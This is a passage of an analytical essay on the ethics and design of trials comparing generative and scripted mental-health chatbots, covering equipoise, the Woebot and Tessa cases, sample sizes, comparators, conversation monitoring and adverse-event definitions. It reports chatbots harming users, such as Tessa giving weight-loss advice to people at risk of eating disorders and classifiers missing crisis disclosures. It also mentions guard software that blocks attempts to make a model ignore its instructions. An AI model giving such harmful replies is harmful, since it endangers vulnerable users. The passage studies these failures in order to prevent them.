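Charles Fried, a Harvard law professor, introduced the idea in his 1974 book *Medical Experimentation*. He held that patients have a right to personal care from a doctor who is loyal to them and chooses treatment for their sake alone. Fried rejected the argument that randomisation is fair because everyone has the same chance of getting the better treatment, as Dove (2017) explains in a *Book review* of the 2016 edition. He thought everyone in the trial bears the burden, because the researchers choose nobody's care purely for that person's good. One of the 200 depressed adults in the imagined trial might get a chatbot that suits her perfectly, but only because she was randomly assigned to it.

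Fried wanted doctors to be candid and patients to choose, but he did not want to ban randomised trials. Joffe and Truog write in *Equipoise and Randomization* that his objection applies when a doctor prefers one of the treatments and the patient could get it outside the trial. Patients often can't get a new drug outside a trial, but most people can use a generative chatbot for free on their phones. On Fried's view, a psychologist who believes generative chatbots help more than scripted ones would have to tell each patient so before offering the trial.

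Few trials could meet a standard that requires the evidence for both arms to be exactly even, because the people who develop a treatment usually think it works. Freedman (1987), in *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research*, called this standard theoretical equipoise and described it as "balanced on a knife's edge", since the first pair of results is enough to upset it. He proposed clinical equipoise, which exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about the preferred treatment. A researcher may strongly favour one arm, and even want it for their own family, provided they accept that competent colleagues favour the other. If the preference rests on more than a hunch, they may have to disclose it to participants.

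People often forget Freedman's further requirement that a trial be designed so that a successful result could reasonably be expected to settle the dispute. He criticised "fastidious" trials, which are so tightly controlled that no clinician would act on the result. A study that compares two chatbots for a fortnight in people with no symptoms could easily fail this requirement, even if the disagreement behind it is honest.

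### Can a trial be fair without equipoise?

In *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics*, Franklin Miller and Howard Brody (2007) argue that equipoise confuses two principles. Everyone agrees, they say, that a trial should start from a question nobody can yet answer, but it doesn't follow that no participant may get a treatment known to be inferior. For example, researchers comparing a new antidepressant with a placebo may not know whether the drug beats the placebo, but they do know that the placebo group is going without drugs that work.

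They also denied that equipoise preserves a doctor's duty to the patient. A doctor who picked treatments by coin toss, and then avoided finding out which one the patient had received, would be a bad doctor. They argued that research is a different activity because it aims at knowledge for future patients. Participants need protection from exploitation, which requires a valuable question, a sound design, fair selection, reasonable risks and free consent.

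This approach describes what happens in a trial more accurately, but it gives a committee less guidance. Miller and Brody conceded that their account of exploitation was thin. They asked reviewers to look closely at each trial and at participants' reasons for joining, but did not offer a rule for how much risk a given amount of knowledge can justify, so two members could disagree about the imagined trial and both claim to be applying the approach correctly.

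The philosopher Alex John London defends a limit close to Freedman's but justifies it differently. In *For the Common Good*, he treats research as voluntary cooperation between people who have a claim to be treated as free and equal. He argues that participants should not get worse care than at least a reasonable minority of experts would recommend for them. This limit doesn't depend on a doctor's loyalty to a patient, so it applies even if a software company or a computer science department runs a chatbot trial without a doctor who is treating the participants.

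London's approach also explains why one expert's certainty should not block a trial. A woman with mild depression might consult two psychologists, one who insists on a scripted program and another who insists on a generative one. If she has no reason to trust either more, her choice will be more or less random. Joining a trial would make her care no worse, and researchers would learn from the result.

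London, Kane and Kimmelman (2023), in *Varieties of Community Uncertainty and Clinical Equipoise*, suggest charting expert disagreement by placing each expert on a scale from 0 to 100 according to how confident they are that the new treatment is better. Randomisation is acceptable if there is at least a reasonable minority on each side of 50, but the spread of views also affects whether the trial is worth running. If everyone is near 50 because little is known, laboratory tests may be a cheaper and safer next step. If the experts have split into two entrenched camps, the camp that the result contradicts may reject it. The best time for a large trial is before that split, when most experts still lean towards the existing treatment and a minority has good reason to back the new one.

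A team could make a rough version of this chart before applying to the committee by asking twenty clinicians who have not worked on either chatbot to read the pilot data and mark where they stand. This would take each clinician perhaps half an hour, and it would be better evidence of disagreement than a statement in the protocol that equipoise exists.

### Agreeing on the facts and disagreeing on the balance

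Freedman pointed out that clinical choices usually involve several factors, such as effectiveness, consistency and side effects. The choice between a generative and a scripted chatbot does too. A generative chatbot may understand people better and hold their interest, but it may also fail in ways that a scripted one cannot.

Suppose all the experts guess that, out of 1,000 depressed people, 80 more would recover with the generative chatbot than with the script, and one more would come to serious harm. An expert who thinks one serious harm is as bad as 50 missed recoveries will prefer the generative chatbot, while one who thinks it is as bad as 200 will prefer the script. The break-even point is 80, and reasonable people can disagree about whether the right number is higher or lower even when they agree on the facts.

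Disagreement among experts about how to weigh recoveries against suicide attempts is real clinical equipoise. London and colleagues describe a similar pattern with drugs, where experts can agree about efficacy and disagree about side effects. But this makes it hard to meet Freedman's other condition, that the trial can be expected to resolve the disagreement. A trial can correct experts' estimates of how often each outcome occurs, but it can't determine how many recoveries would outweigh a suicide attempt.

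A trial of 200 people could settle which chatbot to prefer only if the generative one turned out to help no more than the script. Everyone should then prefer the script, because there would be no extra recoveries to offset the generative chatbot's extra harm. If the generative chatbot helped much more, a sceptic could reasonably remain unconvinced, because so small a trial would reveal little about rare harms. The committee can approve the trial as a test of benefit, provided that the team does not present it as a test of safety.

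Participants also weigh the risks and benefits differently. Someone who has waited five months for therapy may accept a small risk for a better chance of feeling well, while someone who survived an overdose last year may not. The consent discussion should therefore explain why experts prefer different arms, as well as saying that nobody knows which is better, because those reasons would help people decide whether to take part.

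Researchers also don't have to randomise every part of a chatbot's behaviour. If experts agree that fixed text and a telephone number are the better response to a suicidal message, there is no equipoise about that response, and the team should use it in both arms. The trial would then compare the chatbots' ordinary conversation. Woebot's makers did much the same in 2023.

### The Woebot trial

Campellone and colleagues randomised 160 American adults to use either a generative version of Woebot (81 people) or the usual rules-based version (79) for two weeks. They recruited entirely remotely in October 2023. Participants had to be new to Woebot, read and write English, and own a smartphone. The team excluded anyone who had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent, or who had attempted suicide in the past year. People with milder suicidal thoughts could join, as could people with no symptoms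 of depression or anxiety. WCG's board, which later exempted the Sona study, approved this trial. The company behind Woebot treated both versions as investigational medical devices.

Both versions led users through the same exercises, such as challenging a negative thought or listing three things they were grateful for. Both also used a risk classifier that scanned every typed message and offered helplines if it detected concerning language. The classifier's training definition covered clear intent to harm oneself or others, or recent action, so it might miss someone who wrote only that they would rather not wake up.

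The generative arm had further protection, so participants never dealt with the model directly. Other software blocked off-topic messages, including attempts to make the model ignore its instructions. Microsoft's filter screened for harmful content, and a final check looked for banned words.

| | Generative | Rules-based |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that users said the chatbot had understood | 286 of 292 (98%) | 178 of 258 (69%) |
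| Satisfaction, from 8 to 32 | 23.5 | 24 |
| Bond with the chatbot after three days, from 1 to 5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Bond at the end | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| Average number of sessions | 10.7 | 12.7 |
| People with at least one flagged message | 17 of 81 | 13 of 78 |
| Serious adverse events | 0 | 0 |
| More comfortable with AI in mental health afterwards | 62% | 66% |

The large difference is in the top row, which the researchers call empathic listening. Each chatbot summed up the user's problem and asked whether it had understood, and the researchers counted how often the user agreed. In one example, the user wrote that they were depressed and had had a stressful day. The generative version replied that the stress of the day seemed to have left them feeling down, and the user answered "pretty much". It is hard to disagree with a paraphrase of what you have just typed, so the 98% is evidence of accurate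 paraphrasing, but not of any therapeutic effect.

People still seem to have liked the two versions about equally. Woebot Health suggests in its own account of the trial that users may find it empathic when the program asks whether it has understood them, even if its guess is wrong. That is plausible, but the trial did not test it.

The blinding worked well, with 66% of participants in the generative arm and 34% in the rules-based arm correctly guessing which version they had. If everyone who guessed wrong named the other version, about two thirds of each arm believed they were using generative AI, so participants could not tell the versions apart. High hopes for AI would then have affected both arms equally, which makes the similar satisfaction scores easier to trust.

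Perhaps people could not tell the versions apart simply because even the generative one was mostly scripted. Participants in the generative arm had 267 exchanges with the program on average, but the language model wrote only about 27 replies for each of them. If every exchange included one reply from the program, about nine tenths of the replies this group read were scripted. The trial is therefore weak evidence about chatbots that generate every reply.

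The published figures for flagged messages contain an error. The counts for the generative arm add up to 78 people, but the arm had 81, and the printed percentages imply that 20 people had a flagged message, not 17. Campellone and colleagues describe the two arms as consistent, but with 17, the rate in the generative arm could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 percentage points lower than in the scripted arm to 16 points higher. With 20, it could be as much as 21 points higher. Flags also record what users wrote, which the chatbot may not have influenced.

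The trial could not show whether the generative version treats depression or anxiety better than the scripted one. The journal article gives no symptom scores. Woebot Health reports that symptoms fell in both groups with no difference between them, but that the study was too small to detect one. The trial also could not show that generative replies are safe for people in crisis, because the software kept the clearest crises away from the model. No serious adverse events occurred among the 81 people in the trial, but that is too few people to rule out rare ones.

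The company also had a stake in the result. It funded the trial and employed all 15 people who wrote the paper. Campellone and colleagues state that the data are confidential, though outsiders may ask for access. The company's involvement doesn't make the findings wrong, and the paper reports equal satisfaction scores, which a company hoping to flatter its new product might have left out. But it would help to have an independent team check the count of flagged users, and they could not easily do so.

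It was fair to randomise these 160 people. Both groups got the same exercises and the same response to a flagged message, and neither group could have used either version outside the study. The trial was reasonable as a pilot, but it would fail Freedman's condition as a final test, because no clinician worried about generative chatbots would change their mind after reading it.

### How many people it takes to detect a rare harm

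Suppose 1% of people using the scripted chatbot have a serious adverse event during the trial, and the generative chatbot doubles this to 2%. Statisticians usually plan for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of people needed in each arm is then roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm and 0.84 sets the chance of detection. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, this comes to 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 people per arm.

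| Rate with the script | Rate with the generative chatbot | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 5% | 10% | about 430 |
| 1% | 2% | about 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | about 23,500 |

With 100 people per arm, the imagined trial could detect a difference in depression scores of about 0.4 standard deviations, which is two points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is five. It would be nearly useless for detecting a difference in serious events. If the generative chatbot doubled the risk from 1% to 2%, we would expect one event in the scripted arm and two in the generative arm. In about four in ten such trials, the generative arm would have as many serious events as the scripted arm, or fewer.

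Running a trial with 4,600 people raises a moral problem of its own. If the generative chatbot really doubled the risk, about 23 people in the scripted arm and 46 in the generative arm would have a serious event, so about 23 people would suffer harm they would have avoided with the script. If nobody runs the trial and a million people use the product for the same length of time, the extra harm would reach 10,000 people, and nobody would have a comparison that could reveal it. Exposing the trial participants is easier to defend because they consented and have clinicians on call, as long as a safety board can stop the trial before all 23 come to harm.

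It would be cheaper to pool smaller trials. Twenty-three trials the size of the imagined one would together have enough people, if they all defined and reported serious events in the same way and used similar chatbots. A committee could make standard definitions a condition of approval. Teams can also count milder, more frequent outcomes, such as a rise in the item 9 score, although a chatbot might affect passing thoughts and suicide attempts differently.

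### What the other group should get

How well a chatbot appears to work can depend on what it is compared with. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a trial published in June 2026 with nearly 1,300 parents who were hesitant about vaccinating their children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Some parents talked to a generative chatbot for at least three minutes, some spent as long reading government vaccine information, and the rest got neither.

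The chatbot made parents more willing to vaccinate than no message did. However, it did no better than written information from an existing web page, and its effect had faded after 45 days while the effect of the reading lasted. Without the reading group, the researchers could have reported the chatbot as a promising new tool. The trial measured intentions after a few minutes' contact, so it can't predict how a month of conversation would affect depression, but it is a good reason to include a cheap alternative as a comparison.

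| What the other group gets | What a good result for the generative chatbot would show | Who goes without what |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting list | Using it is better than waiting, perhaps only because of attention and hope | The control group gets no help from the study until later |
| Written material | Conversation adds something to information | The control group gets nothing interactive |
| Usual care | It adds something to what people already receive | The control group misses only the chatbot, but some of its members may have hardly any care |
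| Scripted chatbot | Generated replies improve on prepared ones | The control group misses flexible replies |
| Generative chatbot without therapy | The therapeutic content matters, beyond having something to talk to | The control group misses the exercises, and may not realise it |
| Another therapeutic generative chatbot | One model or set of instructions is better than another | Nobody gets a non-generative option |
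| Human therapist | It is not much worse than therapy | The chatbot group misses the therapist |

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list answers only the easiest question, whether the chatbot is better than waiting. The Therabot trial used this design. *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* (Kabrel, 2025) points out that the trial had no blinding, so participants' expectations may have inflated the apparent benefit. People on a waiting list know they are missing out, and some may put off looking for help elsewhere because their turn is coming.

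A waiting list can be fairer when there isn't enough of a treatment for everyone. Joffe and Truog recall that Austin Bradford Hill, who helped design the British streptomycin trial for tuberculosis, defended randomisation partly on the grounds that the drug was scarce. This defence usually fails for a chatbot, because letting one more person use it costs almost nothing. It might hold if the staff who respond to crises are scarce and can safely look after only 100 users at a time.

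Kabrel recommends a control chatbot that chats but leaves out the therapy. This would separate the effect of the therapeutic exercises from the pleasure of having something to talk to. This is a lot to ask of depressed people, who may confide in the chatbot for a month without knowing that the researchers designed it not to treat them. The consent form would need to mention that participants might be given such a chatbot.

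It may also be impossible to build a chatbot that has no effect on its users. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, examine a four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI that assigned people to different kinds of chatbot conversation. They argue that impersonal conversation would have been the best stand-in for a placebo. Yet loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use appeared to worsen more in that group than in the personal one, though most of these differences were not statistically significant. Because everyone used a chatbot, the trial can't show how people would have fared without one.

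A trial comparing a generative chatbot with a scripted one can also mislead if it finds no difference between them. Depression rises and falls by itself, and Miller and Brody warn that when two treatments for such a condition perform alike, both may have worked or neither. Symptoms fell in both Woebot groups, which fits either explanation. A third group given usual care or written material would help to show which is right. Splitting 200 people into three groups instead of two would raise the smallest difference the trial could reliably detect from about 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, so the team should recruit more people if it can.

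In *Investigating Placebos and Controls Used in Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Intervention Trials*, Druart, Faria and colleagues (2026) set out a plan to systematically classify the comparators researchers have chosen in studies published since January 2023. They had not begun full screening when they submitted it. They worry that dull comparators make chatbots look too good, and that comparators with active ingredients hide real benefits. A committee can already use the questions on their form to check whether the team explained its choice of comparator, whether the comparator matches the chatbot for time, attention and appearance, and whether participants could guess which one they had.

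For the imagined trial, a scripted chatbot is a sound main comparator because the team wants to know whether generated replies are worth their extra risk. A waiting list would not answer that question, and it would be less fair because it would leave depressed people with less help.

### When the control group already has a chatbot

Researchers cannot stop participants in the scripted group from using ChatGPT outside the trial. Druart and colleagues cite a British survey in which 37% of adults had used AI chatbots for emotional or mental health support. In the Woebot trial, about 80% of participants already used some kind of AI.

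Such use of consumer chatbots shrinks the difference that the trial is trying to measure. If 37% of the scripted group also uses a consumer chatbot with the same effect as the study's, the measured benefit falls to 63% of the true one, and the team needs about two and a half times as many people to detect it. Harm also becomes harder to detect. If the true rates of harm are 1% with the scripted chatbot and 2% with the generative one, the scripted group's rate would rise to 1.37%, and the trial would need about 6,500 people per arm instead of 2,300. A trial could report "no difference in safety" largely because many people in the scripted group were exposed to the same risk as the generative group.

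The team could ask participants to avoid other chatbots during the study, but some would ignore the request, and others would lose a source of support they rely on. It seems better to let people keep using other chatbots and measure that use. The team could ask participants in both arms the same short question each week about which chatbots they had used for emotional support and for how long. Researchers should not drop the heavy users from the analysis, because people who turn to ChatGPT when the scripted chatbot disappoints them may differ from those who don't.

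People in the scripted group can still use free generative chatbots outside the trial, so it is hard to argue that randomisation denies them a benefit they could not get elsewhere. That doesn't mean they are being treated well, because the chatbots they find on their own phones may lack the filters and clinicians that made the committee willing to approve the generative arm.

### Results about models that have gone

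The Woebot trial used two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and text-curie-001, that few people still had access to by the time the results were published. OpenAI had withdrawn both from its own service in January 2024, about 16 months before the paper appeared. Woebot Health closed its app in June 2025, a few weeks after publication.

This makes Freedman's condition difficult to meet, since a trial can hardly settle a dispute about a product that no longer exists. The trial's evidence that a team can constrain a language model with filters and fixed exercises for two weeks is still useful, but its count of bad replies applies only to those models and instructions. A newer model may be less safe. Stamatis and colleagues found far more harmful replies from GPT-5.1 than from GPT-5 in the same test.

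A team can keep its trial results useful for longer by saving its instructions, filters and a few hundred test conversations, and running them again on each replacement model. If the new model does clearly worse than the one in the trial, the trial's result should no longer reassure anyone. Good scores are weaker evidence that the result still applies, because test conversations don't measure whether depressed people get better.

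A scripted comparator helps here because researchers can store the script and reuse it unchanged five years later. Trials of three successive models against that script would have the same fixed reference point, unlike trials that each used whichever rival chatbot was popular that year.

### Tessa, the script that changed

A scripted chatbot is a fixed reference point only as long as it remains scripted. In 2022 Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and colleagues published a trial of Tessa, a scripted chatbot intended to prevent eating disorders. They randomised 700 women at high risk to either Tessa or a waiting list. The women who used Tessa became somewhat less worried about their weight and shape, and the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, offered the chatbot to the public.

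In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, reported that the chatbot Tessa had suggested she lose one to two pounds a week, eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day and weigh herself regularly. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, tried the chatbot and got similar answers. NEDA took Tessa down within days.

The researchers had not written that advice. Cass, the company that ran the software, said it had added a generative question-and-answer feature in 2022. NEDA said nobody had told it about the change. There is no public count of how many people received such replies or came to harm, so Tessa is a warning about how a failure can happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

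Many doctors would give the same advice to a healthy person who wanted to lose weight, but it was dangerous for the people likely to be reading it. A specialist checking a script would have removed it at once, but an ordinary content filter might not flag it. A team that adds generated replies to a script therefore needs filters designed for its own participants.

Tessa's trial also did not test the choice NEDA faced, which was whether to close a helpline staffed by people while keeping the chatbot. Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues had shown that Tessa was better than waiting, but had not compared it with support from a person.

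A committee that regards the scripted arm as the safe one should ask who can alter it. The contract should forbid the vendor from switching on new features during the trial without the team's written agreement and the committee's approval. The team can check this by running a short program each night to confirm that every reply in the scripted arm matches a sentence on the approved list, apart from blanks such as the user's name. If a reply has no match, someone has changed the script or the vendor has added a feature, and the team should switch the chatbot off until it knows which.

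## Who watches the conversations, and what should stop the trial?

Researchers can check each night whether a scripted chatbot's messages match its script. But a generative chatbot has no approved sentences to check against, so somebody has to read what it writes during the trial, or use software to select what to read. In most of the 21 studies that Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed, the researchers reported no human monitoring while people were using the chatbot.

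### Reading every reply

Clinicians supervised every reply in the Therabot trial, and trained counsellors watched the replies of VCounselor, a counselling chatbot, live throughout each session. Having a person read the conversations catches more than any other method because the reader sees both what the participant discloses and how the chatbot answers. Readers can still miss harms that never appear in the text, such as a cancelled therapy appointment. They can also miss slow changes if a different person reads each day, so it makes sense to give each participant the same reader throughout.

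How soon staff can respond to a disclosure depends on when they are reading. VCounselor's counsellors were present for the whole session and could respond at once, but participants in the imagined trial can open the chatbot at 2 a.m. Suppose the 100 people in the generative arm each receive 260 replies over four weeks. At 20 seconds per reply, reading all 26,000 would take about 144 hours, or 36 hours a week, which is roughly one full-time job. Watching live around the clock would take 168 hours a week and at least four full-time staff, who would spend most of each night waiting. If one person read from nine to five on weekdays, a message sent on Friday evening could go unread until Monday morning, about 64 hours later.

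In a trial of 200 people, reviewing every interaction by hand might take one extra salary for a month. That is a modest cost, and a team that has never tested its chatbot on depressed people should expect to pay it. Olisaeloka and colleagues doubt that such review could work in ordinary services, and they are probably right about a product with a million users.

### Reading on set days

In the smoking study, Abroms and colleagues had staff read BeFreeBot's conversations two or three times a week to look for alarming comments by the chatbot, such as suggestions that might lead to harm. Staff with that instruction could easily skim the participants' own messages, where a disclosure would appear.

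*Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance* (Schäfer, Krause and Köhler, 2026) describes a study of the chatbot Clare at the Charité hospital in Berlin. People can text or phone Clare. No clinician monitored the conversations live. Clare's software looked for signs of risk and directed people to crisis services, and two members of the research team read anonymised transcripts twice a week. They checked for risks the software had missed as well as for bad replies, which is better than checking for bad replies alone. But the team did not measure how often the software missed a case or raised a false alarm, so the study does not show how well this arrangement worked. The researchers also excluded anyone who reported suicidality from their analysis, so their results on mood and loneliness do not cover the people for whom the monitoring mattered most.

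Anonymised transcripts protect privacy, but a reader who finds a disclosure needs a way to reach the participant who wrote it. A committee should ask who can match a transcript to a telephone number, and whether that person works on the days when transcripts are read.

Suppose staff read every Monday and Thursday at noon, and that messages arrive evenly through the week. The gap from Monday to Thursday is three days, and the gap from Thursday to Monday is four. A message has a 3/7 chance of falling in the shorter gap, where it waits 1.5 days on average, and a 4/7 chance of falling in the longer one, where it waits two. The average wait is therefore

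3/7 × 1.5 + 4/7 × 2 ≈ 1.8 days

and the longest is four days, for a message sent just after the Thursday reading. The same method works for other timetables.

| Reading days | Average wait | Longest wait |
|---|---|---|
| Monday and Thursday | 1.8 days | 4 days |
| Monday, Wednesday and Friday | 1.2 days | 3 days |
| Monday to Friday | 0.9 days | 3 days |
| Monday, Wednesday, Friday and Sunday | 0.9 days | 2 days |
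| Every day | 0.5 days | 1 day |

Increasing message readings from three a week to five, all on weekdays, does not shorten the wait for a participant who writes on Friday afternoon. Four readings that include a Sunday give the same average wait as five weekday readings, but a shorter maximum wait. These figures exclude the time between someone reading the message and calling the participant. Even daily reading is too slow for an emergency, so scheduled reading can only be a second check behind something faster.

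### Using a risk classifier to choose what staff read

Software can scan a message within seconds of its arrival. The system described in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) assesses each new message along with all earlier ones, and labels it safe, self-harm or harm to others. Other systems scan later; Sona's classifier, for example, examined the transcript only after the conversation had ended. In either case, a human must then respond to the alert, so fast detection is of little help on a Saturday if the clinicians don't return until Monday.

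A classifier's sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations that it leaves alone. The classifier in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* had a sensitivity of 88% on two outside test sets, so it missed about one case in eight.

Data from real use suggest a similar rate. Ash's own classifier had missed all 80 cases that clinicians confirmed in the audit by Stamatis and colleagues. It had caught another 456 of the conversations that the audit's model flagged. Even if all 456 were real cases, the classifier missed 80 of 536, or about 15%. Ash nearly always offered a crisis line in those 80 conversations, but staff in a trial that relied on the classifier for alerts would not have known about them.

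*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) reports a pilot with about 300 people in which classifiers flagged 76 of 7,493 sessions. Clinicians judged all 76 flags to be correct, then checked 1,200 randomly chosen sessions for missed cases and found none. The classifiers may have caught every case, but by the rule of three, up to 0.25% of sessions could still contain a missed one. That would be about 19 sessions in the whole pilot, or one in five of all cases.

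False alarms are common even with an excellent classifier because most conversations contain no crisis. For example, if 50 of 10,000 conversations contain active suicidal thoughts (an assumed figure that will vary between trials), a classifier with 100% sensitivity and 99.4% specificity flags all 50. It also wrongly flags 0.6% of the other 9,950, or about 60. Staff therefore get about 110 alerts, and more than half are false.

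The next table applies published figures to the same 10,000 conversations.

| Classifier | True alerts | False alerts | Missed cases | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above (100% sensitivity, 99.4% specificity) | 50 | 60 | 0 | about 45% |
| The flagging model in the Ash audit (100%, 99.2%) | 50 | 80 | 0 | about 39% |
| *Risk Governance*, tested on single prompts written by people (88%, 98%) | 44 | 199 | 6 | 18% |
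| *Risk Governance*, tested on Reddit posts (88%, 94%) | 44 | 597 | 6 | 7% |

The 100% sensitivity in the Ash audit is based on only six real cases, and the true figure could be as low as 54%. In that sample of 600 conversations, the model raised 11 flags, six of them correct. That share is higher than in the table because about 1% of the sampled conversations contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm, twice the rate assumed in the table. If the rate were 5%, as it might be in a trial of depressed people, about 90% of the alerts from the classifier in the first row would be correct.

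The staff of a small trial can review a lot of false alarms. If 200 participants used a chatbot as often as people used Woebot, they would have about 4,700 conversations in four weeks. The classifier in the first row would produce about 50 alerts over that time, fewer than two a day. The one in the last row would produce about 300, or 11 a day, and a clinician who spent five minutes on each would need just under an hour a day. A setting that produces too many false alarms for a product with a million users may therefore work well in a trial, and the committee should press the team to choose higher sensitivity even if it means more false alarms.

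The team can usually adjust the threshold for human review. Stamatis and colleagues ran their flagging model four times on each conversation. In the September batch, 576 conversations had at least one flag, but only 258 had three or more. Reading all 576 more than doubled the workload and turned up no further conversation in which Ash had failed to offer help, although a team could not have known that without reading them.

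Staff should read the flagged transcript before they call the participant, since a needless call could upset someone who was quoting a song. People are fairly reliable at this step. In the Ash audit, two psychologists agreed on 332 of 343 conversations, much higher agreement than clinicians reach when they rate how concerning a chatbot's reply is. Software is a poor substitute for people in judging how urgent a case is. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review, found that chatbots broadly agreed with experts about very low and very high suicide risk, but consistently failed to distinguish the levels in between, where many depressed participants will fall.

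To find out what the classifier misses, a team has to check conversations it did not flag. Random sampling is inefficient. If six missed cases lie among some 9,750 unflagged conversations, a reader who samples 500 has only about a one in four chance of finding any. A second model with a looser threshold narrows the search, but it has to run during the trial. The audit by Stamatis and colleagues sampled de-identified transcripts of past use from users who had opted in. An audit like that can show a company how its product performed, but by the time clinicians read a missed disclosure, nobody can help the person who made it.

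### Asking participants directly

All three methods depend on what people type into the chatbot, but a questionnaire can find problems in someone who talks to the chatbot only about work. It also works for people on a waiting list, who have no chatbot, so it is the fairest way to compare harm between arms. If staff read transcripts only from the generative arm, they will find more problems there simply because they looked.

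*Optimizing expectations in an internet- and mobile-based intervention for depression* (Schaeuffele, Heinrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for monitoring participants' safety in a German trial of 720 adults. The treatment is a fixed online program, not a generative chatbot, but a chatbot trial could use the same monitoring. Participants complete the PHQ-9 every week during the six-week program. Anyone who scores 1 on item 9 gets emergency numbers and encouragement to use them. Anyone who scores 2 or 3 also gets a telephone appointment with the trial's clinical supervisor. At six and twelve weeks, the team asks about suicide attempts, life-threatening experiences and stays in hospital.

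With weekly questionnaires, someone whose suicidal thoughts begin on a random day waits three and a half days on average before anyone asks, and up to seven. In the German trial, the gap between questionnaires grows to six weeks once the program ends. People can also lie on the form or stop filling it in, and someone who is getting worse may well do that. A missed questionnaire should therefore prompt a message and then a call. The same should happen when a participant who used the chatbot every night stops using it, because a classifier can only flag risk in conversations.

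For the imagined trial, a committee could reasonably ask for a weekly questionnaire, a classifier that scans every message in both arms, and a clinician who reads each alert within an hour, seven days a week. Staff should also read every conversation of the first 20 or so participants in the generative arm. If they find that the classifier misses little, the team can propose reading less.

### What counts as an adverse event?

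Once staff find a problem, they have to decide whether to record it. Olisaeloka and colleagues found formal monitoring of adverse events in only two of the 21 studies, the trials of Woebot and Therabot. None of the 21 defined what an adverse event would be for a generative chatbot.

The two teams that did monitor recorded different things, so readers can't compare their chatbots. Woebot's team listed four undesirable replies, including the one that described drinking fondly. Therabot's team counted inappropriate medical advice that staff had to correct. Both lists consist mainly of software faults and don't show how many people got worse. A report of "no adverse events" is even less informative when the study didn't define what would count as one.

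Olisaeloka and colleagues report that an FDA advisory committee has called for adverse event definitions specific to AI. Until regulators provide them, each protocol needs its own. The definitions proposed here take their serious events from the German trial. The list of software faults starts from the harms that Olisaeloka and colleagues say nobody measures with a validated tool, such as hallucinations, failed crisis responses and bias. The last row follows the Sona team, which counted undelivered alerts and system downtime among its outcomes.

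| Kind of event | Examples | How the team would find out |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm to a participant | Death, a suicide attempt, another life-threatening event, a stay in hospital | Questionnaires, calls, the emergency contact |
| Other worsening | Item 9 rises from 0 to 2; new self-harm; a belief that the chatbot is sending secret messages | Questionnaires, transcripts |
| Harm to care or daily life | The participant stops a medicine, cancels therapy or gives up sleep to keep talking | A direct question every week |
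| Fault in the chatbot | A missed crisis, invented medical facts, agreement with a delusion, worse replies to people who write in dialect | Transcripts |
| Fault in the safety system | An alert reaches nobody, staff skip a reading, a vendor exposes the conversations | System logs, staff reports |

The team should count harms to people separately from faults in the system. A dangerous reply that the participant ignored belongs only in the fourth row, and a suicide attempt belongs in the first even if the chatbot did nothing wrong. Each entry also needs a date, the trial arm, the exact version of the model, and a judgement on whether the chatbot may have contributed. Someone who does not work for the developer should make that judgement after reading the whole conversation. Drug trials have no equivalent record of what the treatment did to a patient the night before an overdose.

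Protocols often list "expected" events, which teams then report more slowly. Suicidal thoughts are expected in a trial of depressed people. If the protocol only lists them as expected, 30 people could develop them in one arm and five in the other without anyone having to flag the difference. The protocol should also state how many cases would be more than expected.

### A published study with no event log

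*Multimodal data processing for affective perception in AI-supported developmental bibliotherapy* (Zhou and Kang, 2026) is an example of how little a reader can conclude when these records are missing. In spring 2025, 45 students at a Chinese university library signed up for three weeks of reading groups combined with an AI chatbot for expressing their feelings. Thirty-eight finished, and 36 of them reported moderate or considerable benefit.

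Zhou and Kang state that no verified log of adverse events was supplied, and warn readers not to infer that none occurred. Their paper does not name the ethics committee or give an approval number. It also does not document the AI model's name and version, its safety filters, the plan for escalating a crisis, or whether anyone monitored the conversations. Some passages look like notes to the researchers that were left in the published article, such as "The authors should confirm which elements were implemented contemporaneously."

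None of this proves that the study lacked ethics review or that anyone was harmed. A diagram of the study indicates that the students gave informed consent, and the interview guide used with nine of them included a question about unsafe or uncomfortable replies. But the platform's privacy policy kept the researchers from seeing the conversation logs, so they relied on students' accounts and the screenshots students chose to share. Seven students left the program for unknown reasons. The satisfaction of 36 students is weak evidence that those who stayed found the program pleasant, but it is not evidence that the program was safe.

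A committee could have caught most of these problems before the study began. If a platform will not let researchers see conversations, even with participants' consent, the team cannot use any method that relies on transcripts. It needs another platform or a study population at much lower risk.

### Safety boards

A research team that has spent three years building a chatbot is badly placed to judge whether two suicide attempts in a month are a coincidence. A safety board makes that decision instead, and it can look at the results for each trial arm without revealing them to the team.

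The German trial's board has three researchers who know internet-based treatments and are independent of the team and the funder. It will meet once a year to review recruitment, dropout and adverse events, and the team will also report serious adverse events to it. Annual meetings may be enough for a program whose content was fixed before the trial and tested in several earlier ones. But if the 720 participants join at a steady rate over two years, about 360 will enter between meetings.

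In the imagined trial, the board could meet when the first 20 people have used the generative chatbot for a week, again after 50 and 100 people, and within two days of any serious event. An annual meeting would come too late, after everyone had finished. The board needs a psychiatrist, a statistician and someone who understands language models, none of them paid by the vendor. A small pilot may not need a full board. One independent clinician with the authority to pause the study could be enough if the protocol gives their name and telephone number.

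### Rules for pausing and stopping

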